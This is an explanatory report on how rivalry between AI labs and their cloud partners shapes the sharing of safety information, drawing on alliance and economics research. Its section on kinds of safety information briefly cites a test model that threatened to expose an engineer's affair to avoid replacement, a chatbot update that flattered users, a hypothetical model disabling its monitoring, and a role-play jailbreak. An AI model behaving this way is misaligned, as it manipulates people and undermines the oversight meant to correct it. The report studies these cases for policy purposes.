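# How rivalry between AI labs and their commercial partners affects the sharing of safety information

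## Which AI companies are both partners and rivals, and what safety information do they hold?

Coopetition is cooperation between firms that also compete with each other, as when two carmakers develop an engine together and then sell rival cars built around it. It has become the norm in artificial intelligence. A frontier lab, a company whose models are among the most capable, needs computing power on a scale that few firms own, and a great deal of money to pay for it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can supply both. They are the three largest cloud companies, which rent out data centres to other businesses, and each also develops AI models.

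Such models can do harm when they make mistakes, when people misuse them, or when they act in ways that nobody intended. The companies that build and run them usually learn of these dangers first. Safety information is knowledge of these dangers and how to prevent them. The companies that might exchange it have one of two relationships with each other.

Labs that sell competing models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, have no joint products or shared finances, and they compete for the same customers and engineers. They tell each other about dangers by publishing the information, by sharing it privately as a favour, or under an agreement of their industry body.

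A lab's commercial partner may own part of the lab, run the lab's models in its own data centres, license or resell them, or supply the chips. A flaw in the lab's model therefore soon affects the partner too. But the partner may also sell a competing model. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, sells it computing power, and markets its own Gemini models against Claude.

### The commercial ties in late 2026

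Much of what the public knows about these partnerships comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over contracts and internal documents on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) put the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion, $8 billion and $2.55 billion respectively. The labs promised to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending".

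Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the oldest of the three and dates from 2019. Microsoft provided capital and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. In return, it received a share of OpenAI's revenue and access to its models, which it uses in its Bing search engine and Copilot assistants and resells through its cloud, Azure. The two companies confirmed in a joint statement in April 2026 that Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. They also compete for the same customers. Businesses can get OpenAI's models from either OpenAI or Azure, and the public can use either ChatGPT or Copilot. Microsoft also has its own models, including the Phi series.

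Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two early backers, also host its models and sell competing ones. Amazon supplies capital, data centres and its own Trainium chips, which Anthropic's engineers help design. In return, it holds a stake that it valued at $190.4 billion in June 2026, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). It also sells Claude on Bedrock, its online catalogue of AI models, alongside its own Titan and Nova models. Google similarly has shares in Anthropic, counts it as a very large customer for its chips, and offers Claude alongside Gemini in its Vertex AI catalogue.

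Amazon and Google have little formal say in Anthropic. They would own 14.7% and 13.7% of the company after the public share sale it filed for on October 26, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026), but their shares generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this non-voting class as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon and Google get their leverage from supplying computing and customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (reported from the same filing by EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Anthropic has committed to buy at least $269 billion in computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

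Until late 2025 the big investors were split, with Microsoft backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backing Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia committed to invest in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and Fortune (2026) lists both among its backers. Microsoft gained a second supplier of leading models for its cloud, and Anthropic gained a third large cloud host. In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest in OpenAI. That deal made Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI also had a deal with Google's cloud by April 2026.

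| Partner and lab | Partner's investment | Lab's promised purchases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% of OpenAI, worth $135 billion in October 2025 | $250 billion on Azure | The Next Web |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026 | At least $110 billion on AWS, May 2026 to April 2036 | EconoTimes |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion by January 2025; option on up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic lists | Google's AI chips | FTC, EconoTimes, Bishop |
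| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $38 billion on AWS, plus $100 billion over eight years | The Next Web |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion on Azure | *Anthropic IPO Preview* |

The table leaves out two other partnerships. Anthropic's filing lists more than $750 billion of computing deals, and according to Bishop, more of that goes to Google's chips and Elon Musk's SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. SpaceX took over Musk's AI lab, xAI, in early 2026, so Anthropic also rents machines from another maker of rival models. In January 2026, Apple agreed with Google to base its next generation of models on Gemini. The deal gives Apple a stronger assistant and gives Google a place on a competitor's phones. The two companies compete mainly in phones and assistants, and much less in frontier models.

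### What a partner gets to see

A cloud company learns things about its partner lab that an ordinary competitor could not. FTC staff found that several of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell what resulted from them. At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their working time at the other company. One firm called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. At least one cloud company could obtain its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

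The internal documents leave little doubt that the cloud companies understood the competitive value of this. One company described its partnerships as a bridge to use until its own model became competitive. Another wrote that it could "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining such models by partnering. The labs had noticed this too. One cloud company recorded that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and a document from one of the five firms described the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

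A cloud company that runs a catalogue of models can also see their prices and how heavily customers use each one, including models from labs in which it has no stake. The journalist 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays a Reuters account of an earlier, confidential version of Anthropic's filing. In that version, Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers can see its pricing and terms, which could influence how much computing power they allot to it and how hard they promote its models. Anthropic acknowledged that its dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest.

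FTC staff concluded that in at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. A cloud partner with such a term sells the model to its own customers from the first day, so it needs to know by then what can go wrong. Cloud partners may also run their own safeguards. Microsoft, for example, advertised its own content filtering as a reason to buy OpenAI's models through Azure. The same model can therefore have different defences depending on who sells it, and each seller may discover attacks that the other has not seen.

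The FTC study relies on documents that the companies submitted up to September 2024, before the newer ties existed, and the staff redacted so much that readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson stressed that the study was quick and narrow, covering three partnerships between five companies. A larger gap is that none of the five requests in the FTC's orders mentioned safety. They dealt with contracts, influence, exclusivity and competition. The study is therefore good evidence that detailed technical knowledge passes between these partners, but it offers almost no evidence on whether they share warnings. One exception is a spokesperson's remark about Microsoft giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. The spokesperson said that Microsoft would continue to receive information and that regular meetings would serve, among other things,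 "stronger collaboration across safety and security".

### Six kinds of safety information

Labs produce much of their safety information by testing. In red-teaming, employees, outside specialists or other AI models attack or provoke a model to find its failures before others do. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the main results and the safeguards. Attackers can read the card too, so labs leave out working attacks and much of the technical detail. A partner or rival that wants more information has to ask the lab for it.

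The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body through which leading labs exchange warnings. Its web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Findings about misaligned behaviour, incidents and protective methods also matter to these companies, and are different enough to need their own categories.

**Flaws and jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. Suppose a tester finds that a long role-play set in a chemistry class gets a model to give a recipe for a nerve agent. Every company that serves the model needs to know, and so do rival labs, because an attack on one model often works on others. The Frontier Model Forum also includes data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in a model's training data, in this category. A report of a flaw shows the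 recipient where the sender's safeguards are weak. If the report includes the full attack, it is also an information hazard, because anyone who obtains it can use the attack.

**Threats from attackers.** A lab might learn the network addresses and false account names of a group that is trying to steal a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The cloud host needs this warning at once because the weights are stored on its machines, and other labs need it because the group may target them next. The host can also warn the lab, since it monitors the network. Such warnings reveal little about how the model works, but they may reveal what the sender monitors or that someone has already broken in.

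**Results on dangerous capabilities.** Labs test whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as through biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and how far it can act without human direction. A result might be that novices with the model's help complete more steps of a hazardous laboratory procedure than novices with a search engine. A company that hosts the model needs this information to decide which customers should have access. A rival with a similarly capable model would also want it, as a reason to run the same test before release. But these results also show how capable the model is, so a lab that shares them before launch gives competitors advance notice of what it is about to release.

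**Findings about misaligned behaviour.** A model is misaligned when it pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives a well-known example. In a fictional office scenario, the model read e-mails indicating that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often threatened to reveal the affair. Businesses that let a model read and act on their e-mail would benefit from knowing this, as would labs that train their models in similar ways. Reporting the behaviour does some harm to a lab's reputation, and explaining its cause is more damaging to the lab because it has to describe how it trained the model.

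**Incidents and near misses** are failures that reached real users or systems, or nearly did. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, after the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Anyone who offers the same model or plans a similar change can learn from the case. OpenAI later traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. A rival could use that explanation to avoid the same problem, but also to learn how OpenAI tunes its chatbot.

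**Protective methods.** A lab may know how to stop a danger as well as how to find it. In early 2025 Anthropic described constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that filter what goes into and comes out of Claude. They are trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Rival labs can use the idea for their own models. A cloud host may need the details more urgently if it offers the lab's model to customers and has to run the filter itself. But the details are commercially valuable, because a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests makes a better product. They would also help an attacker look for gaps in the filter.

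## How do allied competitors decide what knowledge to share and what to guard?

Rival makers of cars, electronics and satellites formed alliances long before AI labs did, and management researchers have studied how much these firms tell each other. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularised the word coopetition with their 1996 book of that name. They used game theory to argue that cooperation and competition complement each other, because firms can enlarge a market together and then compete for shares of it. Maria Bengtsson and Sören Kock argued in a 2000 article that the two contradict each other, and that firms cope by cooperating in activities far from the customer, such as research, and competing close to the customer, in sales. Two brewers, for instance, might share a system for collecting empty bottles and still compete for shelf space.

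Hoffmann, Lavie and colleagues (2018), in *The Interplay of Competition and Cooperation*, reviewed this research and accepted that an alliance can follow either pattern. They also concluded that it gave managers too little practical guidance on how to balance sharing knowledge with protecting it.

Allied competitors have to guard some of their knowledge because firms often join alliances to learn from their partners. Gary Hamel's 1991 study of international alliances described them as races in which each partner tries to absorb the other's skills without losing its own. Kale, Singh and Perlmutter (2000) report in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances* that Hamel's case studies showed the winner is the firm that sets out to learn and organises itself to do so. Openness puts a firm at a disadvantage because it makes the firm easier to learn from.

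Kale and his co-authors give the example of the car factory that General Motors and Toyota ran together in the United States. General Motors wanted to learn Toyota's manufacturing methods, and Toyota wanted to learn how to manage American workers. But Toyota also wanted to protect its skills in small-car design and supplier management, and General Motors wanted to protect its skills in managing dealerships. Researchers call it knowledge leakage when a company loses such know-how beyond what the partners agreed to exchange. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998) describes the choice as being a "good partner" or winning the "race to learn".

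### Private and common benefits

In *The dynamics of learning alliances*, Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) tried to explain why some alliances become races and others do not. They distinguished common benefits, which all members of an alliance enjoy, from private benefits, which a single member takes away for use in its own business. Suppose Amazon's engineers, while hosting Claude, find a way to run large models with fewer breakdowns. The better service for Claude's customers is a common benefit because it helps both Amazon and Anthropic. If Amazon then uses the same technique for its own Nova models, that gain is private.

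In one model of alliances, partners compete hardest when a firm's ratio of private to common benefits is high. A firm can collect a private benefit as soon as it has learned what it wants, even if its partner has learned nothing. A common benefit usually depends on both firms learning enough to make the joint product work, so a firm that expects mostly common benefits wants its partner to learn too. A firm that expects mostly private benefits has reason to learn quickly and teach slowly, and it may lose interest in the alliance once it has learned what it wanted.

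The ratio depends partly on what each firm does outside the alliance. Khanna and his co-authors measured this with relative scope, roughly the share of a firm's markets that the alliance covers. If an alliance covers one of a firm's ten markets, the firm may be able to apply what it learns to the other nine, while a partner that works only in the alliance's market has nowhere else to use it. Khanna concluded in *The Scope of Alliances* (1998) that researchers can misread an alliance if they study it in isolation, because some of its benefits come from business largely unrelated to it.

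Amazon and Anthropic are far apart on this measure. AI models are Anthropic's main business, whereas Amazon also runs shops, sells advertising and rents out computers. Amazon could use much of what it learns about building models outside the alliance, especially in Nova. On this reasoning, Amazon should be more eager to learn and Anthropic more guarded. The company documents that FTC staff quoted fit that pattern, though they may concern other partnerships.

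A warning usually gives a competitor less of an advantage than a training method does. If a jailbreak lets customers on Amazon's cloud get dangerous instructions from Claude, both companies suffer, so the benefits of reporting it are mostly shared. An account of how Anthropic retrained Claude to resist the jailbreak would also help Amazon improve Nova, its own model. One message could contain both, and a company that worries about revealing its training method may delay the whole message or make it less informative.

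Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, objected that the framework relied on simple economic models and was "somewhat disconnected from the process of alliance management". The objection has force here because, within a company, an engineer or a lawyer decides whether to send a particular file, perhaps in a hurry and without knowing what the partner could do with it. Khanna and his co-authors themselves discussed why firms might depart from the behaviour their theory treats as optimal. Their model helps identify which partner has more reason to hold back, but it can't be used to decide what a particular file should contain.

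### How two satellite makers sorted their information

*Managing tensions related to information in coopetition* (Fernandez and Chiambaretto, 2016) examines a single space project that two competing satellite makers, Astrium and Thales Alenia Space, carried out together. Each could expect to bid against the other for later contracts. Technical and financial information caused the most difficulty. For example, a cost estimate helps partners agree on a budget, but a detailed breakdown could also show one of them how low the other can bid next time.

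The companies first sorted information by how critical it was to the project's success. They built an information system specifically for the project, put the critical information there for both to use, and withheld what the project did not need. The system served as a formal control on what they shared.

That boundary did not work for information that was critical but also appropriable, meaning that the partner could easily use it for its own gain outside the project. Withholding such information would hurt the project, but sharing it would help a competitor. The project managers worked around this problem informally by combining detailed figures into totals and leaving out calculation methods and cost structures before they shared the information. The partner could use the result but could not easily reconstruct how the other company had arrived at it.

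The managers could do this partly because they worked in a joint project team. Le Roy and Fernandez (2015), in *Managing Coopetitive Tensions at the Working-group Level*, describe such a team in a space programme of the same two companies. The companies kept the team separate from the rest of their organisations and governed it as equals through a dual management committee. Le Roy and Fernandez also found that individual project managers had to accept the contradiction of cooperating with people whose employer remained a competitor. A manager in that position knows what the project needs and which knowledge the home company most needs to protect.

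The evidence is narrow. A third paper, Fernandez, Le Roy and Gnyawali's *Sources and management of tension in co-opetition* (2014), also relies on Astrium and Thales Alenia Space, and all three papers share authors. They show that two serious competitors managed to sort information in this way. They do not compare the project with a similar one that shared everything, or much less, so they cannot show how much the sorting contributed to the project's success.

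### The same test for AI safety information

Criticality and appropriability can also be used to sort the safety information a lab might give a commercial partner. In this example, the joint project is the sale of a lab's model through a partner's cloud. The table gives the response that the satellite companies' practice would suggest for each kind of information. The placements are a judgement about typical cases, since Fernandez and Chiambaretto did not study AI.

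| | Partner could gain little from it elsewhere | Partner could gain a lot from it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint project needs it** | **Share in full:** flaws and jailbreaks; threats from attackers; incidents in a model that the partner offers | **Share in a reduced form:** results on dangerous capabilities; findings about misaligned behaviour; protective methods that the partner has to run |
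| **Joint project does not need it** | **Withhold:** near misses in models that the partner does not offer | **Withhold:** protective methods that only the lab runs |

Information about attackers is the easiest to decide to share, because the host has to protect the model's weights, and the thieves' account names would not help it build a better model of its own. Flaws and jailbreaks are also worth sharing, because whoever runs the safeguards needs to see an attack in order to block it. The host may use the report to fix the same weakness in its own model, but the lab would lose few customers as a result.

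Incidents need more care. In a case like GPT-4o's flattery, a partner that offers the model needs to know how it is behaving to decide whether to withdraw it, but doesn't need to know which training signal caused the change. The description of the incident therefore belongs in the top left of the table, and the detailed explanation in the bottom right, unless the partner also needs the explanation to make its own version of the model safe.

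Results from dangerous-capability tests help the host decide who gets access, but they also show how capable an unreleased model is. A lab can reveal less by reporting that the model crossed a danger threshold and recommending limits on access, without giving the scores or the test tasks. For misaligned behaviour, the lab can describe what the model did and under what conditions without explaining how it was trained, and the partner's customers will still know enough to take precautions.

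How much a lab needs to share about a protective method depends on who operates it. A partner has little need for the design of a filter that only the lab runs. Even if the partner runs the filter, the lab can supply a finished one and withhold the training examples, much as the satellite managers passed on a figure without the calculation behind it.

A total cost may be as useful for planning a satellite as a detailed breakdown, but a summary of a jailbreak may be useless to the engineer who has to block it. Sharing less detail protects the sender, but it can leave out what would have prevented harm. The sender may not notice because it does not run the partner's systems. A joint team like the satellite companies' could help, since people from both sides would judge what the work requires.

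Fernandez and Chiambaretto defined information as critical if a project needs it to succeed, which leaves out dangers to everyone else. This is a problem for near misses. Suppose a lab trains an experimental model, finds that it tries to disable its monitoring, and abandons it. The joint project does not need this information, because no partner will ever offer the model, but another company about to use the same training method could need it badly. Applied strictly, the definition would also give two rival labs with no joint project no reason to warn each other of anything.

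The table also omits information hazards. The only danger it covers is the partner's own gain, but a jailbreak can do harm even if the partner has no commercial use for it. A lab may therefore want to restrict access to information in the top left of the table for reasons unrelated to competition. Appropriability also depends on the recipient, because a partner with stakes in several labs has more places to use what it learns.

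### Safeguards that make rivals more open

Researchers have used larger samples and other cases to examine which arrangements help competitors work together. They measured things such as new-product sales, learning, alliance design and the degree of cooperation, but not accidents avoided. An alliance could do well on all these measures while one partner withheld a serious warning, because the harm might be rare, come years later or fall on people outside both companies. The findings are better evidence of what makes rivals willing to exchange knowledge than of what makes their products safe.

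Allied firms can guard their knowledge by doing less together. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, examined 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and involved at least one electronics or telecommunications equipment firm. They compared alliances that only did research with those that also manufactured or marketed products together. They argued that some leakage is unavoidable in any research alliance, since partners pick up hints about each other's strategy, data to benchmark themselves against, and the names of people worth hiring. But firms can often hide much of their practical know-how by dividing the research into separate parts, which becomes much harder when they also make and sell a product together.

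The sample supported this, especially for marketing. Among alliances limited to research, 15% linked firms whose main business was in the same narrowly defined industry, compared with none of the 37 that combined research with marketing but not manufacturing. Partners from the same country, whom Oxley and Sampson took to be closer competitors, were also less likely to go beyond research. However, firms added joint manufacturing more often when they had similar technical knowledge, which suggests that they needed to understand each other well enough to do the work.

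Oxley and Sampson considered whether fear of antitrust law could explain the result, since authorities may scrutinize rivals more closely when they sell together. They thought this unlikely because US law had become more tolerant of joint research and production, and because antitrust concerns should have had a clearer effect on whether rivals formed jointly owned companies. However, their measures of competition were crude, and the same-industry effect was statistically weak in their main analysis, even though the figures on marketing were stark.

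The partnerships between AI labs and cloud companies are unusual by this standard. Amazon and Google market Claude alongside their own models, a kind of joint activity that the electronics rivals avoided. This marketing role is also one reason they need safety information that a partner involved only in research could do without. Narrowing the alliance would protect Anthropic's secrets, but Anthropic would lose a large sales channel.

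Rivals can also share ownership. In a joint venture, the partners own a separate company together, so each loses money if the work fails and each has a right to supervise it. Oxley and Sampson found that partners with a joint venture were more willing to take on a wider range of activities. They did not find that competitors chose this structure more often, and in several of their analyses, firms in the same industry chose it less. *Choosing Between Safeguards* (Lioukas and Reuer, 2020), a later study of research alliances across a variety of industries, found instead that direct competitors were more likely to rely on shared ownership than to narrow the alliance. Lioukas and Reuer argued that shared ownership lets competitors monitor what they exchange. Both studies found that firms use both safeguards, but it remains uncertain which one rivals prefer.

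A cloud company's stake in a lab is a weaker arrangement than a joint venture. Amazon and Google gain if Anthropic does well, so they have a reason not to damage it. But their shares are largely non-voting and do not let them supervise Anthropic as a joint owner would expect to. Any right to see test results or incident reports would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract.

Kale and colleagues put more weight on "relational capital", their term for the trust, respect and friendship that grow between individuals who work together across company lines. People who trust their counterparts share more, and they know whom to ask. The researchers argued that trust also protects secrets, because partners who value the relationship are less inclined to steal from each other. In their survey of alliances of US-based firms, relational capital and a cooperative way of handling conflicts were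 associated with both more learning and better protection. It is hard to tell cause from effect in such a survey, since managers may trust a partner because it has not yet taken anything from them.

Some AI companies embed employees at a partner, and these employees could build this kind of trust. They could pass on a warning quickly, but they could also pass on much other information, and trust makes both easier. The survey does not show that this trust would last if the partner's own model became a serious competitor.

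Personal ties may also matter less when an alliance has more than two members. Rouyre and Fernandez (2019), in *Managing Knowledge Sharing-Protecting Tensions in Coupled Innovation Projects among Several Competitors*, studied Galileo, a European satellite navigation project involving several competing firms. Each firm had to worry about leaks and about the others forming a coalition against it. Rouyre and Fernandez found that informal mechanisms did little to manage these tensions. A centralised project structure worked better because it let firms share knowledge formally while protecting them from unwanted transfers to competitors.

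Galileo is consistent with the Astrium and Thales study, in which informal methods were important. Two managers who know each other can agree on which details to remove from a document, but with several competitors, each additional recipient could leak the information, and no manager can keep track of them all. Lioukas and Reuer found a related pattern, which they attributed to the difficulty of monitoring: when an alliance had multiple partners, firms tended to limit its activities rather than rely on equity. Galileo is only one case, though, and it is a large public programme with a central project structure. AI companies that only buy from and invest in each other have no such structure unless they create one.

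Once a firm receives knowledge, it must also get it to the right people. *Coopetition and product innovation performance* (Estrada, Faems and de Faria, 2016) used a survey of 627 innovative manufacturers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The survey covered whether each firm had worked with competitors on innovation between 2004 and 2006, whether it gave employees incentives to share information inside the company, and whether it used formal protection (patents, industrial designs, trademarks or copyrights). The researchers measured success by the share of a firm's 2006 sales that came from products new to the market.

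They split the firms into four groups according to whether they had internal incentives, formal protection, both or neither. Working with competitors was associated with significantly higher sales of new products only among firms that had both. They argued that internal sharing lets a firm use what it learns, while legal protection limits what it loses. They had expected firms with neither to suffer from working with competitors, but found no significant harm. They suggested that these firms may have felt so exposed that they told their partners very little.

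"Only" is a strong claim to make from these results. About 79 firms in the sample had worked with competitors, and the analysis divided them into four groups. The estimated effect was 0.08 (standard error 0.04) for firms with both mechanisms and 0.05 (standard error 0.07) for those with internal incentives alone, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also left out secrecy, for lack of data, and AI companies probably rely on secrecy more than on patents to protect their training methods and unpublished test results.

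The point about internal sharing applies more readily to AI labs. A lab may warn the team at its cloud partner that manages the partnership, and that team may never tell the engineers who run the safeguards. The lab may also have demanded strict barriers inside the partner to keep its secrets from a competing model team, and those barriers could make the warning less likely to reach the engineers.

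### Present and future competition

Firms also look ahead when they decide how open to be. Farazi, Chiambaretto and colleagues (2024), in *Unbundling the impact of current and future competition on cooperation*, studied 180 projects in which biopharmaceutical competitors worked together on research and innovation. They distinguished the competition that partners already faced from the competition they would face later, and examined how near the later competition was. Cooperation rose with present competition up to a point and then fell. The approach of future competition directly reduced cooperation and also changed how present competition affected the partners.

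Researchers have not found the same curve everywhere. Chen, Dai and Li studied 320 firms in 52 Chinese research consortia and found a U-shape. A firm produced less joint research when a moderate number of market competitors were present than when there were few or many. The two studies measured different things, since one looked at the degree of cooperation in a project and the other at a firm's research output with fellow members. *Competition and R&D cooperation* argues that the curve should rise and then fall if the gains from combining knowledge dominate, and fall and then rise if the losses from leakage do, which may explain such differences. The intensity of today's rivalry alone is therefore a poor basis for predicting how open two AI companies will be.

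The finding on future competition has a closer parallel in AI. If a host treats its partnership with a lab as a bridge to its own competitive model, as one company in the FTC's study did, the lab can expect a stronger rival later, even if their models hardly compete now. If AI companies behave like the drug companies, cooperation should weaken as the host's competitive model nears release. But drug companies can often follow a competing product through years of clinical trials, while a lab may not know how good its host's next model is until shortly before it comes out.

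## When does it pay to warn a rival about a danger?

The satellite makers could sort their information by asking what the joint project needed. Rival labs usually have no joint project, so they need another reason to help each other. Suppose a lab's red team tries a new jailbreak on several companies' models and finds that it works on a competitor's. If the lab cares only about its own profits, it gains by warning the competitor when

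e × q × (S − G) + R > C

- q is the chance that the flaw leads to an incident if nobody warns the rival.
- e is the share of that risk that the warning removes.
- S is the harm that the incident would do to the lab that found the flaw, for example because customers lose trust in AI or governments restrict every lab.
- G is the profit that the lab would make from customers who leave the rival after the incident.
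- R is the value of the warnings that the lab can expect in return.
- C is the cost of what the message reveals, such as the lab's testing methods or a weakness in its own model.

Multiplying e by q gives the amount by which the warning lowers the chance of an incident, and S − G is the lab's net loss from an incident. If the lab would win more business from the incident than it would lose, S − G is negative, and a more effective warning leaves the lab worse off. Its only reason to warn the rival would then be the hope of getting warnings in return.

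The table applies the inequality to three cases. The numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | q | e | S | G | R | C | Value of warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full warning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 300 | 200 | 2 | 15 | 10 | Stay silent |
| Redacted warning | 0.1 | 0.6 | 300 | 200 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Warn |
| Full warning, finder owns part of the rival | 0.1 | 0.8 | 500 | 200 | 2 | 15 | 26 | Warn |

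A full warning lowers the chance of an incident by eight percentage points. An incident would cost the lab a net $100 million, so this reduction in risk is worth $8 million to it. The favours it can expect in return are worth another $2 million, which brings the total benefit to $10 million. The lab doesn't send the warning because doing so would reveal secrets worth $15 million.

If the lab leaves its testing methods out of the warning, the warning becomes less useful to the rival but much cheaper to send. It then costs $4 million and is worth sending if it removes more than a fifth of the risk.

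Owning part of a rival can make a company willing to warn it without making the company willing to share everything it knows. The company loses money when the rival does, so it has more to gain from preventing the incident. In the example, it would profit from sending even the full warning, but it would profit more from sending a redacted one, which would be worth $20 million and cost $4 million. The full warning becomes more profitable than the redacted one only when S − G exceeds $550 million.

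The lab's calculation leaves out most of the people an incident would hurt. Suppose the incident would do $2 billion of harm in total. The full warning would prevent $160 million of expected harm, but the lab withholds it because sending it would lose the lab $5 million. A modest payment or legal duty could change that decision.

Real labs can't estimate these values precisely, and their employees may warn a rival simply because they think it is right. But economists have studied several parts of this calculation, including what firms get in return for helping a rival.

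### What a lab can expect in return

Engineers at competing firms often share technical knowledge. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. All ten firms in his original sample traded proprietary know-how, some of them with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call a contact at another firm, who would usually help if the information wasn't vital to that firm's position and the caller seemed able to return the favour. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free. Von Hippel then added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had described it as an exception. Quanex did not trade know-how, and said it had nothing to learn from the others.

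Von Hippel explained the trading with a simple model. Two firms each have a piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece is worth v to a firm if its rival has it too, and v + x if the firm alone has it. Each firm therefore ends up with 2v if both share and v + x if neither does. A firm that takes without giving gets 2v + x and leaves the other with v.

When v is larger than x, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better by trading information than by keeping it to themselves, but in a single exchange each is tempted to take without giving. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can keep trading, because a firm that cheats loses future help. When x is larger than v, both firms do better by keeping quiet.

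The value of secrecy can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged know-how freely, but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract and started again once it was awarded. Secrecy matters more just before a bid because a competitor has no time to develop the same know-how itself. Labs might become more guarded before a major model launch for the same reason.

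A jailbreak that another competent red team could soon find is a good candidate for this kind of trade. Von Hippel gave safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry, as an example of knowledge that competitors may benefit from spreading widely. But the trade may be uneven, because a lab with an unusually good red team will find many flaws in its rivals' models and may get few useful reports back.

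Engineers can also misjudge the value of what they give away. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton from a steel shape that no other minimill could roll, until its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting. Von Hippel's pilot interviews also suggested that trading know-how was rare or absent among firms that make parts from powdered metal. His evidence on trading came from the firms' own accounts, which he could not check.

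Economists have also modelled longer conversations, in which competing firms take turns offering ideas and each idea builds on the last. The firms can stay honest if p × b ≥ θ, where p is the chance that the listener comes up with a further idea, b is the value of each new idea as a fraction of the one before, and θ is the share of customers for whom the firms compete. If p is 0.8 and b is 0.9, they can stay honest as long as they compete for no more than 72% of their customers. If the ideas do not build on each other, a firm always gains by misleading its competitor, because the competitor discovers the lie only after the conversation has ended.

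Two labs developing a defence together might meet this condition. One describes a filter, the other finds a way around it, and the first uses that attack to improve the filter. A lab that reports a single finished finding may get nothing back, so it has less reason to share it.

### Free-riding and price competition

Sharing can also affect how much safety work the recipient does itself. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend money to protect their computers and share some of what they learn. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects the recipient as well as a dollar of its own spending.

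Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on security on their own. If a binding agreement requires each firm to share half of its knowledge, each needs to spend only about $6.7 million, because the other firm's knowledge provides protection worth another $3.3 million. Both are as safe as before and save money. In more general versions of the model, security can rise or fall, but sharing still leaves both firms better off.

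When firms choose how much to share, each has an incentive to share nothing. If the first firm stops sharing while the second continues, the second goes back to spending $10 million. The first then receives $5 million worth of protection and needs to spend only $5 million itself. The second firm has the same incentive, so the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything.

Gordon and his co-authors reached this result even though they assumed that a firm neither gains nor loses when its rival suffers a breach, so S and G are both zero. They noted that profiting from a rival's breach would be a further reason not to share. In their model, a firm that shares gets less back because its rival does less research of its own. This effect probably matters more for expensive test results and protective methods than for a single warning, since a rival is unlikely to shrink its red team because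 a competitor reported one jailbreak.

They also suggested a remedy in which an organisation could charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, and pay each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. Each firm would then have as much reason to prevent the others' losses as its own. An equity stake has a similar but weaker effect, because a company that owns 15% of a lab bears roughly 15% of any fall in the lab's value.

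Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by including customers and prices. In their model, a firm that shares information about its security breaches risks a leak that could drive customers away. But sharing also makes customers more confident in its competitor's product, so the competitor can raise its price, which lets the first firm charge more too. When products are close substitutes, firms gain more from avoiding a price war, so stronger competition can lead to more sharing.

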